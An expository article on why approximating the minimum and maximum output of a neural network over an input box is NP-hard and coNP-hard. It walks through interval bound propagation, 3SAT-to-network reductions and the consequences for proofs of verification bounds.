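# The computational hardness of approximating the minimum and maximum output of a neural network

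## The range of a neural network and the terms needed to discuss it

A feed-forward neural network is a function that computes its output from a list of numbers by passing values through units, without loops. Each unit takes a weighted sum of earlier values, adds a constant, and applies a fixed function of one variable, called the activation, to the result. The most common activation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

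The network f: [0,1]^m → [0,1] has m inputs and one output, all between 0 and 1. The set [0,1]^m is a box (a square for two inputs, a cube for three), and rescaling the inputs turns any other box into this one. Because f is continuous and the box is closed and bounded, f has a smallest output l and a largest output u over the box, and it takes every value in between. The interval [l, u] is the range of the network. Evaluating f at a single point takes little computation, but the range depends on the values of f at infinitely many points.

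### Output bounds as safety claims

Suppose a vehicle has two sensors whose readings x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, and the one-unit network f(x1, x2) = σ(4x1 + 2x2 − 3) signals an obstacle when its output is at least 0.5. At the readings (0.5, 0.8), the weighted sum is 0.6 and the output is about 0.65, so the network signals an obstacle. If each reading can be wrong by up to 0.05, the possible readings form a box. The output increases with both inputs, so its minimum over the box is at the corner (0.45, 0.75), where it is σ(0.3), or about 0.57. The network therefore still signals an obstacle for any error of that size. If each reading can be wrong by up to 0.2, the minimum is σ(−0.6), or about 0.35, and the network can fail to signal the obstacle. The obstacle signal is "robust to errors of size ε" exactly when the minimum output over the box of readings within ε of the measured ones is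 at least 0.5.

The minimum was easy to find because a single unit with positive weights always reaches it at a known corner. This shortcut doesn't work for networks whose hidden layers have weights of both signs.

Real systems have the same kind of requirement. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units, from an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It proves, for instance, that the networks always output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is sufficiently far away. For a classifier with many classes, one can subtract the score of the correct class from the score of a rival and ask whether the difference ever rises above 0. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) expresses robustness as such a bound on the maximum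 of a linear combination of outputs over all permitted inputs.

### Range approximation

An exact range may be more than a user needs. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, define an approximate version. For an error δ > 0, the task is to find numbers a ≤ b in [0,1] such that

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ [a, b] ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ].

The right-hand inclusion stops the answer from overshooting the true range by more than δ at either end, and the left-hand one stops it from falling short by more than δ. Put simply, a must lie within δ of the true minimum and b within δ of the true maximum. If the range is [0.2, 0.9] and δ = 0.1, any a from 0.1 to 0.3 will do, together with any b from 0.8 to 1. (When the range is narrower than 2δ the left-hand interval is empty, and the inclusions taken literally ask for slightly less. The condition on the two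 ends is the one that Wang and colleagues check in their own argument for large δ.)

The interval [a, b] may not contain the whole range, but the wider interval [a − δ, b + δ] is guaranteed to contain every output. In the sensor example, an answer of a = 0.56 with δ = 0.02 would prove that the output never drops below 0.54. An answer of a = 0.51 with the same δ would be inconclusive, because the true minimum could be as low as 0.49.

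The problem is trivial when δ is at least 1/2. One can answer a = b = 1/2 without looking at the network, because l and u both lie in [0,1] and are therefore within 1/2 of that answer. The threshold scales with the output range, so it would be 5 for a network with outputs between 0 and 10. Wang and colleagues proved that range approximation is both NP-hard and coNP-hard for every δ below 1/2, for networks built with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh or almost any other activation in use. Accepting a coarser answer therefore does not make the problem gradually easier, at least in the worst case.

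### Searching, ruling out and reporting both ends

A tester of a neural network looks for an input with a high output, ideally close to the maximum. This is called falsification when the output violates a stated property. A certifier wants to rule out every output above some limit, which is called verification. Range approximation estimates both the minimum and the maximum output, and it provides both kinds of information. If b is close to u, then some input produces an output near b and no input produces a much higher one.

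When a search succeeds, anyone can check the input it found by running the network once, but a failed search provides no comparable evidence that such an input doesn't exist. Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with a small image classifier and a picture of an "eight" whose pixels an attacker may change by up to 0.1. They ran projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, for 200 steps from each of 10 random starts. The network still classified the worst image found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found a permitted change that made the network classify the image as a "two".

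Minimum and maximum, by contrast, are interchangeable. If f is a network with outputs in [0,1], then so is 1 − f, which needs only a change of sign and an added constant at the end. Its outputs are high exactly where those of f are low, and therefore

min f = 1 − max(1 − f).

Any method that approximates the maximum to within δ for every network can therefore also approximate the minimum to within δ, so running it twice solves range approximation.

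### P, NP, coNP and reductions

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes stays below some fixed power of that length. P is the class of yes/no problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve.

The standard examples of apparently harder problems come from logic. A Boolean formula combines true-or-false variables using AND, OR and NOT. It is satisfiable if at least one assignment of truth values makes it true, and a tautology if every assignment does. The formula (X OR Y) AND (NOT X OR NOT Y) is satisfiable because it is true when X is true and Y is false, but it is not a tautology because it is false when both variables are true. A formula with m variables has 2^m possible assignments, more than 10^30 for a hundred variables, so trying them all is impractical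 for formulas with many variables. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether a formula is satisfiable or whether it is a tautology.

NP contains the yes/no problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. Satisfiability is in NP because a satisfying assignment is such a proof. coNP contains the yes/no problems whose "no" answers have short, checkable proofs. The tautology problem is in coNP because a single assignment that makes a formula false proves that it is not a tautology. Proving that a formula is a tautology seems to require accounting for all 2^m assignments, and nobody has found a general way to do this in a short proof. A formula is a tautology exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable. Every problem in P is in both NP and coNP. Most researchers believe that P differs from NP and that coNP is not contained in NP, but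 neither belief has been proved.

Falsification and verification correspond to these classes. If a network outputs more than 0.9 on some input in the box, that input is a short proof that it does, provided that the input has a short description and the network is quick to run. One such input is enough to refute the claim that the network never outputs more than 0.9, which is true only if it holds for every input in the box.

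A polynomial-time reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast translation that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A fast algorithm for B then gives a fast algorithm for A, so B is at least as hard as A. This is called a Karp reduction. A Cook reduction instead lets a fast algorithm for A call a solver for B many times. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and coNP-hard if every problem in coNP does. It is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and also lies in NP. One reduction from a problem already known to be hard is enough to prove hardness. Satisfiability is NP-hard and tautology is coNP-hard, so reducing satisfiability to a problem about networks proves that problem NP-hard, and reducing tautology to it proves it coNP-hard.

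Range approximation returns two numbers, a and b, rather than a yes or no. Calling it NP-hard means that a fast procedure for finding a suitable a and b would also give a fast procedure for satisfiability. If the problem is NP-hard, no fast method works for every network unless P = NP, but the range of a particular trained network may still be easy to approximate.

### Promise problems and gaps

An approximate maximum is not enough to answer every yes/no question about the true maximum. If b = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the true maximum could be 0.45 or 0.55, so we cannot tell whether the output ever exceeds 0.5. Proving that approximation is hard requires a yes/no question that can be answered from an approximate maximum.

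Even, Selman and Yacobi introduced promise problems in *The Complexity of Promise Problems with Applications to Public-Key Cryptography* (1984). A later survey, Goldreich's *On Promise Problems* (2005), divides the possible inputs into yes-instances, no-instances and disallowed strings. An algorithm solves the problem if it distinguishes yes-instances from no-instances, and it may do anything on disallowed strings. The "promise" is the guarantee that the input is not disallowed. A gap problem is a promise problem whose yes-instances have a high optimal value and whose no-instances have a low one, with a gap in between.

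For networks, Wang and colleagues use this gap problem:

- yes-instances are networks whose maximum exceeds 1/2 + δ;
- no-instances are networks whose maximum is at most 1/2 − δ.

An estimate b within δ of the maximum is above 1/2 for every yes-instance and at most 1/2 for every no-instance, so comparing b with 1/2 distinguishes the two. With δ = 0.1, for example, the maximum is above 0.6 for yes-instances and at most 0.4 for no-instances, so an error of 0.1 cannot put b on the wrong side of 1/2. If distinguishing yes-instances from no-instances is NP-hard, then approximating the maximum to within δ is also NP-hard. For δ of 1/2 or more, the gap problem is trivial because a network with outputs in [0,1] cannot have a maximum above 1, so there are no yes-instances.

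The promise in a promise problem may be hard to check, and familiar inferences about ordinary yes/no problems can fail. Goldreich gives the example of a promise problem that is in both NP and coNP and is NP-hard under Cook reductions. If an ordinary yes/no problem had these properties, NP would equal coNP, but the existence of such a promise problem does not seem to imply this.

### Interval bound propagation

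Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to bound a network's outputs over a box of inputs. It replaces each number in the computation with an interval guaranteed to contain it. Adding two intervals means adding their lower ends together and their upper ends together. Multiplying an interval by a negative constant multiplies both ends and swaps them. For an increasing activation such as ReLU or the sigmoid, the method applies the activation to both ends.

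Gowal and colleagues write the rule for a whole layer in terms of the midpoints μ and half-widths r of the incoming intervals. If the layer computes Wx + b, the new midpoints are Wμ + b and the new half-widths are |W|r, where |W| is the weight matrix with all minus signs removed. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. The final interval always contains every output the network can produce on the box, but it may be much wider than the true range.

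A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is enough to show the slack. Let x1 and x2 range over [0,1], and let

f(x1, x2) = ½·ReLU(x1 + x2) − ½·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1).

The sum s = x1 + x2 runs from 0 to 2. When s is at most 1, the second unit is 0 and f equals s/2. When s is above 1, the two units grow at the same rate and f stays at 0.5. The true range of f is [0, 0.5].

Interval bound propagation starts from the same interval [0, 2] for s. The first ReLU leaves it unchanged, and halving gives [0, 1]. For the second unit, s − 1 lies in [−1, 1], ReLU turns this into [0, 1], and halving gives [0, 0.5]. Subtracting the second interval from the first yields [0 − 0.5, 1 − 0] = [−0.5, 1], which is three times as wide as the true range. The output never exceeds 0.6, for example, but the computed upper bound of 1 is too loose to prove this. That bound combines the largest value of the first unit,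 which requires s = 2, with the smallest value of the second, which requires s ≤ 1. No input meets both conditions, but the method includes this combination because it ignores the fact that the units share their inputs.

Cutting the square into smaller boxes and bounding the output on each one separately restores some of that information. If the boxes have side w, where w is at most 1/2, the highest upper bound over all of them is 0.5 + w. Proving the limit of 0.6 therefore requires boxes of side 0.1, and it takes 100 of them to cover the square. A grid that fine over m inputs has 10^m boxes.

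Rewriting the network works much better here. The function ½ − ½·ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) equals f everywhere on the square and uses only one ReLU. Its input, 1 − x1 − x2, lies in [−1, 1], so the ReLU outputs [0, 1] and the final interval is [0, 0.5], which is exact. Tightness therefore depends on the particular network, not only on the function it computes. This is why people try to build or train networks whose propagated bounds are tight from the start.

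### History

The first hardness results concerned exact questions. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved an NP-completeness result for ReLU networks with linear conditions on inputs and outputs. They described the problem as verification, but Wang and colleagues later pointed out that the proof concerns falsification. Wang and colleagues studied approximate answers in a 2020 preprint. An earlier version of their paper claims only NP-hardness, while the version presented in January 2022 at the programming-languages conference POPL, *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, places range approximation strictly above the NP-complete problems if coNP is not contained in NP. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Froese, Grillo and colleagues examined separately how the number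 of inputs and the number of layers affect the difficulty. They found that approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any constant factor is hard even with one hidden layer.

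## Proofs that the maximum and minimum are hard to approximate

### The dichotomy theorem

Let f: [0,1]^m → [0,1] be a network built with a squashable activation, a class that the next subsection defines. The main hardness theorem of Wang and colleagues has two cases:

- if δ ≥ 1/2, range approximation with error δ is trivial;
- if δ < 1/2, it is both NP-hard and coNP-hard.

For networks that run in polynomial time on inputs of finite precision, the theorem also places the second case low in the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes that starts with NP and coNP. The two hardness claims hold without those conditions.

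It was not obvious that the second case would cover every δ below 1/2. Many NP-complete optimisation problems have fast algorithms that come close to the best solution, so a rough estimate of the range might be easy even though finding the exact range is hard.

The threshold of 1/2 comes from Boolean formulas. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the set of values that a formula takes is {0} when it is unsatisfiable, {1} when it is a tautology, and {0, 1} otherwise. Its maximum is therefore 0 or 1, so rounding an estimate with an error below 1/2 gives the exact maximum, which is 1 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Rounding an equally accurate estimate of the minimum shows whether the formula is a tautology. The hardness proofs build networks that approximate formulas closely enough for the same argument to work.

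The imitation would be simple if the activation were a step function, equal to 0 for z ≤ 0 and 1 for z > 0. When X and Y are each 0 or 1, NOT X is 1 − X, X AND Y is step(X + Y − 1.5), and X OR Y is step(X + Y − 0.5). But the proofs have to deal with ordinary networks, whose activations are continuous and so can't jump from 0 to 1, and whose inputs can take any value between 0 and 1.

### Squashable activations

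An activation t is squashable if we can use copies of t, with only constants, addition and multiplication by constants, to build a function that never decreases, approaches a finite limit a as its input goes to −∞, and approaches a larger finite limit b as its input goes to +∞. The sigmoid and tanh already have these properties.

ReLU has no finite limit on the right, but two copies of it are enough. Let

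s(x) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)).

When x is at least 0, the inner ReLU is 0 and s(x) = 1. When x lies between −1 and 0, the inner ReLU is −x and s(x) = 1 + x. When x is below −1, the outer ReLU receives a negative number and s(x) = 0. The graph of s is therefore a ramp from 0 to 1, flat on either side.

The same formula, t(1 − t(−x)), works for other activations that grow without limit. For softplus, log(1 + e^x), it gives a function that rises from 0 to log(1 + e), about 1.31. For the exponential linear unit, which equals x for positive inputs and e^x − 1 for negative ones, the function rises from −1 to 2. The activation z² is not squashable, because networks built from it compute polynomials, and a nonconstant polynomial has no finite limit in either direction.

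Multiplying the activation's output by one constant and adding another makes its two limits 0 and 1. Because the resulting function t approaches these limits, for any tolerance θ > 0 there is a number D such that t(x) is above 1 − θ when x ≥ D and below θ when x ≤ −D. Multiplying the input by μ = 2D/ε puts this transition between −ε/2 and ε/2, so t(μx) is close to a step function when θ and ε are small.

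For the sigmoid and θ = 0.05, D is ln 19, or about 2.94. To place the transition between 0.6 and 0.7, we need ε = 0.1 and μ of about 59. The unit σ(59(z − 0.65)) is then below 0.05 when z ≤ 0.6 and above 0.95 when z ≥ 0.7. The ReLU ramp reaches both its limits exactly, so it needs no tolerance. In either case, shifting the input and rescaling the output gives a near-step between any two levels at any position.

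### Encoding a formula as a network

The reduction for the maximum starts from 3SAT. A 3SAT formula is an AND of k clauses. Each clause is an OR of three literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation. Deciding whether such a formula is satisfiable is NP-hard. The network has one input x_i between 0 and 1 for each variable X_i.

A first attempt could represent the OR of three literals by min(1, a + b + c), which one ReLU computes as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), and then add up the clauses. If every input is 0 or 1, the sum is the number of true clauses, so it reaches k exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Inputs in between spoil this. Take the formula

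(X OR X OR X) AND (NOT X OR NOT X OR NOT X),

which demands that X be both true and false. At x = 0.5, each clause adds three copies of 0.5 and gets 1.5, which the minimum cuts to 1. The total is 2, as if both clauses were true. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) identifies this kind of flaw in the earlier reduction by Katz and colleagues, which works when something outside the network restricts the inputs to 0 and 1 but needs extra gadgets (small sub-networks with one job each) for real inputs.

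Wang and colleagues avoid the problem with three near-steps. The first processes literals, the second processes clauses, and the third produces the output.

| Near-step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| t1, for each literal | at most 0.6 | between −0.2 and −0.1 |
| | at least 0.7 | between 0.5 and 0.6 |
| t2, for each clause | at most 0 | at most −1 |
| | at least 0.1 | between 1/(2k) and 1/k |
| t3, for the whole formula | at most 0 | at least 0 and below 1/2 − δ |
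| | at least 0.5 | above 1/2 + δ and at most 1 |

Each function rises from its lower level to its upper level between the inputs listed. A literal has the value x_i, or 1 − x_i if it is negated. A clause with literal values p, q and r has the value

c = t2(t1(p) + t1(q) + t1(r)),

and the output of the network is

y = t3(c_1 + c_2 + … + c_k).

The construction uses 3k copies of t1, k copies of t2 and one copy of t3. Each near-step takes two ReLUs, which makes 8k + 2 units in total, so translating a formula into a network is fast. Other numbers in the table would also work, as long as the following two arguments still hold.

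### Why the maximum reveals satisfiability

If the formula is satisfiable, the network can receive a satisfying assignment as a list of zeros and ones. Every clause then has at least one true literal, whose value of 1 is mapped by t1 to at least 0.5. The other two literals contribute at least −0.2 each, so the sum is at least 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.1, and t2 gives the clause a value of at least 1/(2k). The k clauses add up to at least 1/2, which t3 turns into an output above 1/2 + δ.

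Now suppose an input z = (z_1, …, z_m), whose entries may be fractions, produces an output above 1/2 − δ. Wang and colleagues round z to a satisfying assignment by setting X_i to true if z_i ≥ 0.6 and to false otherwise. They prove that this assignment works by going backwards through the network.

1. The output is above 1/2 − δ, so the sum of the clause values must be above 0. Otherwise t3 would have returned less than 1/2 − δ.
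2. No clause value can be −1 or lower. The other k − 1 clauses contribute at most 1/k each, or (k − 1)/k in total, which is less than 1 and could not bring the sum above 0.
3. For every clause, the sum of the three t1 values is therefore above 0, because t2 would otherwise have returned −1 or less.
4. At least one literal in the clause has a value above 0.6. If all three were at most 0.6, each t1 value would be at most −0.1 and their sum at most −0.3.
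5. Rounding makes that literal true. If the literal is X_i, then z_i > 0.6 and X_i is true. If it is NOT X_i, then 1 − z_i > 0.6, so z_i < 0.4 and X_i is false.

Every clause has a true literal, so the formula is satisfiable. If a formula is unsatisfiable, no input can produce an output above 1/2 − δ.

The cutoff for a literal has to be above 0.5 so that x and 1 − x can't both exceed it. If an input is between 0.4 and 0.6, neither X nor NOT X counts as true, which removes the false solution at x = 0.5. The levels of t2 are chosen so that one failed clause lowers the sum by at least 1, and satisfying all the others can't make up for it. The sum therefore behaves like an AND.

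The network's maximum is above 1/2 + δ if the formula is satisfiable and at most 1/2 − δ if it is not. These two cases are the yes-instances and no-instances of the gap problem introduced earlier, so approximating the maximum to within δ is NP-hard, and so is range approximation. Falsifying the property "the output never exceeds 0.5" is also NP-hard for any squashable activation, by the same construction. The earlier result for ReLU networks is a special case.

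### The minimum and tautologies

To show that range approximation is coNP-hard, Wang and colleagues start from formulas of the opposite shape: an OR of k clauses, each of which is an AND of three literals. Deciding whether such a formula is a tautology is coNP-hard. The network has the same layout as before and the same final near-step t3, with different functions for literals and clauses:

- t4 maps literal values of at most 0.3 to between −0.6 and −0.5, and values of at least 0.4 to between 0.1 and 0.2;
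- t5 maps clause sums of at most 0 to between −1/(2k) and −1/(4k), and sums of at least 0.1 to 1 or more.

If the formula is not a tautology, some assignment makes every clause false. Each clause contains a false literal, so its t4 values sum to at most −0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = −0.1. Every clause value is at most −1/(4k), so the total is at most −1/4 and the output is below 1/2 − δ.

Conversely, suppose some input gives an output below 1/2 + δ. The total is then below 0.5. If any clause had a value of 1 or more, the others could lower the total by at most (k − 1)/(2k), which is less than 1/2, so the total would be above 0.5. Every clause therefore has a value below 1 and contains a literal with a value below 0.4. Rounding inputs of at least 0.4 to true and the rest to false makes that literal false, so every clause is false and the formula is not a tautology. The minimum is therefore at least 1/2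 + δ for tautologies and below 1/2 − δ for all other formulas.

The first reduction also gives this result without new gadgets. Negating an OR of ANDs produces an AND of ORs, which is a 3SAT formula. If g is the network that encodes this negation, the maximum of g is low exactly when the original formula is a tautology. The minimum of 1 − g is therefore at least 1/2 + δ for tautologies and below 1/2 − δ for other formulas of this form.

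The maximum alone is enough to prove coNP-hardness. In the networks built from 3SAT formulas, the maximum is at most 1/2 − δ exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, and deciding unsatisfiability is coNP-hard. Verification, or proving that a network's output stays low, is therefore coNP-hard, even when the maximum is guaranteed to be either at most 1/2 − δ or above 1/2 + δ. Falsification is NP-hard for the same networks.

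### A network with one input

The contradictory formula from above, (X OR X OR X) AND (NOT X OR NOT X OR NOT X), is small enough to follow through the whole construction. Let δ = 0.4, so the output must be below 0.1 or above 0.9 in the two cases, and choose 0.05 and 0.95 as the levels of t3. There are k = 2 clauses, and 1/(2k) = 0.25. Each near-step is a clipped line, meaning that it is flat, then climbs in a straight line, then is flat again:

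- t1 is −0.1 up to 0.6 and 0.5 from 0.7 onwards;
- t2 is −1 up to 0 and 0.25 from 0.1 onwards;
- t3 is 0.05 up to 0 and 0.95 from 0.5 onwards.

All of these levels lie within the limits in the table. The ramp s from earlier gives each function with two ReLUs, for example

t1(z) = −0.1 + 0.6·ReLU(1 − ReLU(7 − 10z)).

Since each clause repeats one literal three times, the network is

f(x) = t3(t2(3·t1(x)) + t2(3·t1(1 − x))).

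If x is at most 0.6, then t1(x) = −0.1, so the first clause has input −0.3 and value −1. The second clause has a value of at most 0.25, so the sum is at most −0.75 and the output is 0.05. If x is above 0.6, then 1 − x is below 0.4, and the same calculation applies with the two clauses exchanged. The output is therefore 0.05 for every x, and the true range is [0.05, 0.05].

Interval bound propagation gives a very different answer:

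1. Both x and 1 − x lie in [0, 1].
2. After t1, both intervals are [−0.1, 0.5], and three copies add up to [−0.3, 1.5].
3. After t2, each clause has the interval [−1, 0.25].
4. The sum of the two clauses has the interval [−2, 0.5].
5. After t3, the output has the interval [0.05, 0.95].

The network could reach the propagated upper bound of 0.95 only if x were high in the first clause and low in the second. With δ = 0.4, a correct estimate of the maximum is at most 0.45, so the bound's error is far larger than the permitted error.

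Cutting the interval at x = 0.5 makes the upper bound exact. The first clause is always −1 on [0, 0.5], the second is always −1 on [0.5, 1], and interval bound propagation returns exactly 0.05 on both halves. For a formula with m variables, cutting every input at 0.5 also gives an exact upper bound on each piece, equal to the output at the corner of the original box that the piece contains. But there are 2^m pieces, one for each assignment, so this amounts to checking the whole truth table.

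For comparison, take the satisfiable formula

(X OR X OR X) AND (NOT Y OR NOT Y OR NOT Y).

Its network is the same except that the second clause takes a separate input y. Interval bound propagation goes through the same five steps and returns the same interval, [0.05, 0.95], which is now the true range because the output is 0.95 at x = 1, y = 0 and 0.05 at x = 0, y = 0.

This happens for every formula. With clipped lines like these and an upper level of 1/(2k) for t2, each clause has the interval [−1, 1/(2k)], the k clauses add up to [−k, 1/2], and the final interval is [0.05, 0.95]. The true minimum is always 0.05, since setting every input to 0.5 switches off every literal. The propagated bounds are exact for satisfiable formulas and as bad as they could be for unsatisfiable ones, but they are the same in both cases, so they cannot be used to tell which kind of formula the network encodes.

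Random sampling doesn't help much either. If a formula has exactly one satisfying assignment, the output exceeds 0.05 only when every input is within 0.4 of its value in that assignment. An input between 0.4 and 0.6 would count as neither true nor false, so the formula would be satisfied with that variable set either way, giving it a second solution. With m variables, these points therefore fill at most 0.4^m of the box. For 50 variables, a random point has at most about a 1 in 10^20 chance of being one of them. The result doesn't depend on extremely precise inputs, however, because moving any or all of them by up to 0.3 from the satisfying assignment leaves the output at 0.95.

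### Where the gap comes from

Translating a satisfiability problem into an optimisation problem usually produces only a small gap between the optimal values for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) builds a ReLU network from a 3SAT formula. The network's minimum is 0, at the centre of the box, and its maximum is n if the formula is satisfiable and at most n − 1 otherwise. Comparing the exact maximum with n − 1/2 therefore decides satisfiability, and the paper uses this to prove that robustness questions are coNP-hard. But n grows with the formula, so if we rescale the output to lie between 0 and 1, the gap shrinks to 1/n. An estimate with a fixed error such as 0.1 can't reliably distinguish the two cases once n is larger than 10.

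A final near-step removes this limitation. If g is that network, then

0.05 + 0.9·ReLU(1 − ReLU(n − g))

has a maximum of 0.95 when g reaches n and equals 0.05 everywhere when g never exceeds n − 1. Two extra ReLUs have turned a gap of one part in n into a gap of 0.9.

The function t3 plays the same role in the construction of Wang and colleagues. With the clipped lines from the example, the sum of the clause values can range from −k to 1/2. It reaches 1/2 if the formula is satisfiable and is at most −1/2 − 1/(2k) if it is not. The difference between these two values is a little more than 1, while the full range has length k + 1/2, so with 1,000 clauses the difference is about a thousandth of the range. The function t3, which is nearly a step function, maps all sums up to 0 to one level and all sums from 0.5 to another, so the gap in the output is 0.9 for any number of clauses.

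Many other approximation problems don't allow such a step. Max-3SAT, for example, is the problem of finding the largest number of clauses that one assignment can make true. For an unsatisfiable formula with k clauses, the answer may be k − 1, and we can't pass this count through a near-step because the count is the quantity to be approximated. To prove that a rough estimate is hard, one has to transform such a formula so that every assignment fails on at least a fixed fraction of the clauses. The PCP theorem, a result from the 1990s about proofs that a checker can test by reading only a few bits, makes this possible. It implies that, for some constant c < 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which no assignment makes more than a fraction c of the clauses true.

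*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that approximating the minimum output of a ReLU network is NP-hard within any constant additive gap inherited from Max-3SAT, even when the network has a single input and only three or four units per layer.

Counting satisfied clauses alone could not prove hardness for every δ below 1/2, even with the PCP theorem. If each clause contains three different variables, a random assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, because only one of the eight combinations of values makes it false. Some assignment therefore satisfies at least 7k/8 of the k clauses, even if the formula is unsatisfiable. The maximum counts for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas can thus be guaranteed to differ by at most k/8, and an error of k/16 is enough to make the two cases indistinguishable. On a scale from 0 to 1, counting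 could prove hardness only for errors below 1/16. The near-step raises this bound to 1/2 and makes the proof much more elementary.

This also explains why the problem doesn't become gradually easier as δ approaches 1/2. With ReLU, we can choose 0 and 1 as the levels of t3, so the same network works for every δ below 1/2. The sigmoid never reaches its limits, so the last unit of a sigmoid network has to become steeper as δ grows, but only slowly. The required stretching factor is just over 4·ln((1/2 + δ)/(1/2 − δ)), which is about 8.8 for δ = 0.4 and about 28 for δ = 0.499.

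### Slopes and sensitivity

The near-steps are not especially steep. With the levels from the example and k clauses, the slopes of their rising parts are:

- for t1, a rise of 0.6 over a distance of 0.1, or 6;
- for t2, a rise of 1 + 1/(2k) over a distance of 0.1, or 10 + 5/k;
- for t3, a rise of 0.9 over a distance of 0.5, or 1.8.

None of these grows with the number of clauses, and the slope of t2 even falls from 15 for one clause towards 10 for many. The sensitivity of the whole network does grow, because a change in the inputs can affect every clause at once. If each input moves by at most h, each t1 value moves by at most 6h and the sum of three literals by at most 18h. A clause value then moves by at most 18(10 + 5/k)h, the sum of all k clauses by at most (180k + 90)h, and the output by at most

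(324k + 162)h.

For two clauses, the factor is 810. The formula (X OR X OR X) AND (X OR X OR X) reaches this factor because both clauses switch on together, so the output rises from 0.05 to 0.95 as x increases from about 0.6211 to 0.6222. With 1,000 copies of the same clause, an increase of about three millionths in x produces the same rise. The sensitivity therefore increases roughly in proportion to the number of clauses, although clauses that contain different variables may never all switch at the same point.

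Sigmoid networks need somewhat steeper clause units as k grows. The upper level of t2 must lie between 1/(2k) and 1/k, while the lower level is at most −1, so the unit must come within roughly 1/(2k) of its limits. A stretching factor of 20·ln(2k + 2), which is about 152 for 1,000 clauses, achieves this. Numbers of this size take few digits to write, so the reduction stays fast.

The linear growth depends on having a separate input for each variable, so that different assignments are different corners of the box and differ by 1 in at least one input. Bournez and colleagues instead store a complete assignment in the base-4 digits of a single number, using the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. Two assignments to n variables can then be as close as 2·4^(−n), and the network has to magnify that difference to evaluate the clauses. For n variables and m clauses, the sensitivity of their clause-evaluation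 layers grows exponentially in mn, as 4^Θ(mn). The networks of Wang and colleagues are much less extreme, with many inputs, moderate weights and outputs that stay constant over sizeable regions around each satisfying assignment.

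## What the assumption that coNP is not contained in NP implies for verification

### Evidence for high outputs and for upper bounds

An input that produces a high output is a short proof that the network can reach that output, but a true upper bound has no obvious short proof. When interval bound propagation gives a tight enough bound, its calculation is such a proof. For networks that encode unsatisfiable 3SAT formulas, its bound is too loose unless the input box is cut into as many as 2^m pieces. Some of these networks may have much shorter proofs, perhaps in a format nobody has thought of yet, but if coNP is not contained in NP, they can't all have short proofs.

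Assuming that coNP is not contained in NP is the same as assuming that NP ≠ coNP. Swapping the answers "yes" and "no" turns every problem in NP into one in coNP and vice versa, so if one class contained the other, the two would be equal.

The assumption also implies that P ≠ NP. Swapping the yes and no answers of a polynomial-time algorithm gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the complementary problem, so P is closed under complement. If P equaled NP, then NP would also be closed under complement and would equal coNP, contradicting the assumption. Nobody knows whether the converse holds. P and NP could differ even if every tautology had a short proof, as long as no fast algorithm could find those proofs.

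P ≠ NP rules out a fast method that approximates the output range of every network. NP ≠ coNP also implies that some true output bounds have no short proof, so even a prover with unlimited time could not find one.

### The Cook–Reckhow theorem

Cook and Reckhow (1979), in *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*, define a proof system for a set L as a polynomial-time function from strings onto L. A string x is a proof of a statement y if the function maps x to y. Because the function maps onto L, every statement in L has a proof, and no statement outside L has one. The survey *Complexity of Propositional Proofs* describes the same idea as a fast checker that receives a formula and a candidate proof. The checker accepts at least one candidate if the formula is a tautology and rejects all candidates otherwise.

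The definition requires only that a proof can be checked quickly relative to its length. Both a textbook deduction and a complete truth table qualify, although the truth table is very long. A proof system is polynomially bounded if there is a fixed polynomial p such that every provable statement y has a proof of length at most p(|y|), where |y| is the length of y.

The theorem states that the tautologies have a polynomially bounded proof system if and only if NP = coNP. The argument is short:

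1. Suppose such a system exists. A short proof that a fast checker can confirm is exactly what NP requires for a "yes" answer, so the tautology problem is in NP. Every problem in coNP reduces to the tautology problem, so coNP is contained in NP and the two are equal.
2. Suppose instead that NP = coNP. The tautology problem is then in NP, so every tautology has short evidence that a fast algorithm can check. That evidence and its checker form a polynomially bounded proof system.

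The result carries over to networks through the 3SAT reduction. Consider a proof format for output bounds with a polynomial-time checker that takes a network, a limit c and a candidate proof. If every true bound had a proof of length polynomial in the size of the network, we could prove that a 3SAT formula is unsatisfiable by building its network with output levels 0.05 and 0.95 and proving that the output never exceeds 0.5. A short proof of this bound would exist exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so unsatisfiability would be in NP and coNP would be contained in NP. Under the assumption that coNP is not contained in NP, therefore, no proof format has short, quickly checkable proofs for every true output bound. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) likewise notes that finding polynomial-size proofs for all ReLU network queries without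 a counterexample would amount to proving NP = coNP.

The same limitation applies to loose bounds. The network of an unsatisfiable formula has a maximum of 0.05, while that of a satisfiable formula reaches 0.95. A format with short proofs that the output of every network of the first kind stays below 0.9 would therefore still distinguish the two. More generally, for any δ below 1/2, no format has short proofs of the upper bound 1/2 + δ for all networks whose maximum is at most 1/2 − δ, unless NP = coNP.

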